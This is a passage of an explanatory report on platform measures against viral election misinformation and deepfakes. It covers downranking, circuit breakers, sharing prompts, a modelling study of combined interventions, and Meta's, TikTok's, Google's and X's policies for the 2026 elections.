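| 138 groups | They had repeatedly shared links that fact-checkers rated false | −31% per post |
| 275 websites | Fact-checkers had rated widely shared articles false | −41% per article |
| 168 websites, mostly smaller | The same, including little-shared articles | −47% per article |

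Total engagement with these groups did not fall over 2021. Engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, so Facebook's policy probably wasn't the cause. The groups whose administrators had posted the notice kept posting about as often, and low-credibility sites accounted for about 10% of their links before and after. Groups could escape the penalty because Facebook cancelled a strike if an administrator deleted the offending post.

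Penalties that build up over several offences don't affect accounts that post one fake and then go silent, as Matryoshka's do. They could affect the long-lived accounts that amplify Storm-1516's stories, if somebody records their strikes.

Downranking a single post as well as labeling it can reduce harm considerably more than labeling alone. In the running example, a clip gets 400,000 views before the platform attaches a note and 519,000 afterwards. If the platform also downranks the clip and later views fall by 45%, roughly the effect on websites, those later views drop to about 285,000. If a corrected view does half the harm of an uncorrected one, the clip's total harm equals that of about 543,000 uncorrected views, compared with 659,500 for the note alone and 500,000 for deletion. The calculation assumes that views fall as much as engagement does.

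Users often can't tell whether a platform has downranked them, since a post may get few views because few people like it. That makes downranking hard to contest, and it lets people blame censorship when their posts are just unpopular. Facebook did notify group administrators of downranking. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they demote a post and why, but the United States has no such federal rule.

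### Pausing a post until someone has checked it

A circuit breaker temporarily stops a platform from recommending a fast-rising post, or makes the post harder to share, while reviewers decide what to do. In 2022 TikTok said it would keep videos out of its main "For You" feed while fact-checkers reviewed them (Fortune, 2022). If the fact-checkers found a video inaccurate, TikTok would label it and ask users whether they really wanted to share it.

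This suits synthetic media because checking a video can take much longer than noticing that it is spreading. For example, Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026) report in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* that few people noticed the original post of the Talarico video for its first 12 hours, and that its views passed 850,000 only after bigger verified accounts had spread it. X therefore had 12 hours to check the video before it drew much attention, and a circuit breaker triggered when the large accounts joined in could still have prevented most of the views.

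Suppose a clip would eventually get 1,000,000 views, the rate of new views halves every six hours, and reviewers need 12 hours to decide whether the clip is fake. If the platform does nothing in the meantime, the clip has 750,000 views by then. If the platform halves the clip's distribution from the third hour, it has about 521,000. The reduction prevents about 229,000 views before the reviewers decide.

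If the clip turns out to be real, the platform can restore it, and the poster has lost at most those 229,000 views and any further views they would have led to. Wrongly deleting the clip at the third hour would have prevented 707,000 views. A platform can therefore act on weaker evidence when it pauses a post than when it deletes one.

This advantage is smaller close to a vote. If, on the evening before polling day, someone publishes a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe, a 12-hour pause does much of the same damage as deleting it. People who want to suppress a real video could also report it in large numbers to trigger a review. Platforms could reduce both risks by setting a short time limit, after which the pause ends unless a reviewer extends it.

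Pausing a post on one platform also doesn't stop it from spreading on others. Corbeil and Ferentinos describe a video from October 2024 that appeared to show a voting machine in Kentucky switching a vote from Trump to Kamala Harris. It reached 6.1 million views on TikTok, then spread on X, where Joe Rogan reposted it, and on Facebook and Instagram. The footage was real, but officials found no vote switching, and the voter's final ballot was correct. A rule against deepfakes would not have covered the video. A circuit breaker could have, because it responds to how fast a post is spreading, regardless of who or what made it.

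They also argue that a measure that works on one kind of platform may not work on another. Pausing recommendations would have the greatest effect on a service like TikTok, which shows people videos from strangers. On a service where people mainly see posts from accounts they follow, the platform would also need to limit resharing by large accounts. Private messaging has no feed to change, so forwarding limits are the main option there.

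### Several modest measures together

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, the 2022 modelling study that also looked at large accounts, compares these measures in the most detail. Its researchers collected 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election and identified 430 false or misleading stories. They then fitted a model to each period in which discussion of a story surged and died away. The model worked well enough for 454 of these events, which contained about 10.4 million posts.

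The model estimates how many posts about a story will appear in each five-minute interval:

- Expected posts now = exp(α + β × previous virality)
- Virality now = previous virality × decay + log of the total followers of the accounts that have just posted

Virality is an unobserved variable for how visible the story is on Twitter. It rises when accounts with many followers post and fades as people lose interest. The parameter α sets the background rate of posting, and β sets how strongly posting responds to virality. The researchers estimated both separately for each event. They checked the model by running it from the first five minutes of each event, and it produced 10.8 million posts in all, close to the real total.

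They then simulated each measure 500 times. The table gives the fall in total posts.

| Measure | Fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove every post on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove every post on the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce virality by 10% after four hours (circuit breaker) | 45.3% |
| Prompt that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Prompt that cuts sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
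| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

A 10% cut in sharing reduces posts by 26% because each prevented share also prevents the shares it would have led to. The circuit breaker's result is harder to interpret. The expected number of posts depends exponentially on virality, so a 10% cut in virality can produce a much larger cut in posts. If β times virality is 5, for example, the expected number of posts in the next interval falls by 39%. A platform that shows a story to 10% fewer people should therefore not expect a 45% reduction.

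The researchers also simulated removing 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021. The paper reports a 30% reduction, but its interval for that estimate is 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Banning accounts by follower count had a pronounced effect only when the ban covered all accounts with more than about 10,000 followers.

The table's figures for removal and circuit breakers assume that Twitter acts on every false story. If it caught only a fifth of them, removal after 30 minutes would cut posts by roughly 19% instead of 94%. The modest combination makes more realistic assumptions:

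- A circuit breaker cuts virality by 10% after two hours, but only for 5% of stories.
- Twitter removes a fifth of those stories after four hours.
- A prompt cuts sharing by 10%.
- The accounts banned in early 2021 stay banned, and a three-strikes rule covers verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers.

Together these measures cut posts by 53.3% (89% credible interval 48.2% to 58.2%). The stronger version doubles the circuit breakers' coverage and strength, halves response times, doubles the prompt's effect and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

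Most of the modest package's effect must come from the prompt and the bans. Circuit breakers and removals apply to only 5% of stories, so they could cut posts by only about 5% even if they stopped those stories entirely. If the prompt, the existing bans and the three-strikes rule for verified accounts worked independently, multiplying their separate effects would give a 46% to 55% fall in posts, depending on which figure for the bans is right. The package therefore works by combining the measures' separate effects, with little sign that they strengthen each other.

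The size of the prompt's effect is therefore crucial, and the real-world evidence on it is mixed. Twitter's own prompt cut sharing by 20% overall, the same cut as in the stronger package, but by only 5% for right-wing outlets. In the model, a 5% cut would reduce posts by about 15%.

The model is also limited because it counts posts, including replies and corrections, rather than views. It covers only one platform, so it leaves out movement to other platforms. The researchers excluded the false story about Dominion voting machines, which people kept discussing heavily for long periods, and the model would probably fail for any story with heavy news coverage. They could not test their predictions in an experiment. *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, which modelled tweets linking 5G to the coronavirus, also found that combined measures looked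 promising and that a fast response was critical.

The model is most useful for showing what a platform can do about a political deepfake before it knows the clip is fake. A prompt applies to every post, and a circuit breaker needs only a sign that a post is spreading fast.

### What the platforms kept for the 2026 elections

Meta has dropped much of its downranking in the United States. Before the 2024 election, Meta said in a fact sheet that it moved posts lower in the feed when fact-checkers rated them false, with further penalties for repeat offenders. Meta's (2026) plan for the 2026 midterms, published in February, relies instead on AI labels, Community Notes and the removal of posts that break its rules, such as false information about how to vote.

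In August, 19 members of Congress wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the change. They complained that Community Notes "do not stop the spread of the underlying content" (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). X's notes roughly halve later reposts but barely reduce views, so the complaint is slightly overstated if Meta's notes work the same way. The members also asked how long Meta takes on average to remove political deepfakes.

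Meta did keep one form of delay, which blocks new political ads in the final week of a US campaign because there may be too little time to contest new claims. An ad that has already run at least once can continue, so a campaign can launch an AI-made attack ad eight days before the vote and show it until polling day. The block doesn't cover ordinary posts.

TikTok still has the closest thing to a circuit breaker. Before South Africa's 2026 elections, TikTok (2026) said it labels election claims it can't yet verify, asks people to reconsider before sharing them, and stops recommending them in the For You feed. CTech reported the same three steps before Israel's election. TikTok has not published how many videos it limits this way or how many views the limits prevent.

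In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) promised to help voters find reliable information and to protect Google's platforms, which include YouTube, from abuse. YouTube said in 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, but outsiders can't easily check how it applies this policy to political fakes.

X's rules allow it to label deceptive media, limit its reach or delete it. The company hasn't said whether it limited the reach of the Talarico video before deleting the original post. It has not brought back the 2020 retweet prompt, and Twitter's account of that experiment helps explain why platforms abandon such measures. Twitter had also stopped recommending tweets that users' contacts had liked. It found no significant change in the prevalence of misinformation, and people discovered fewer new conversations and accounts.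 Twitter reversed both changes.
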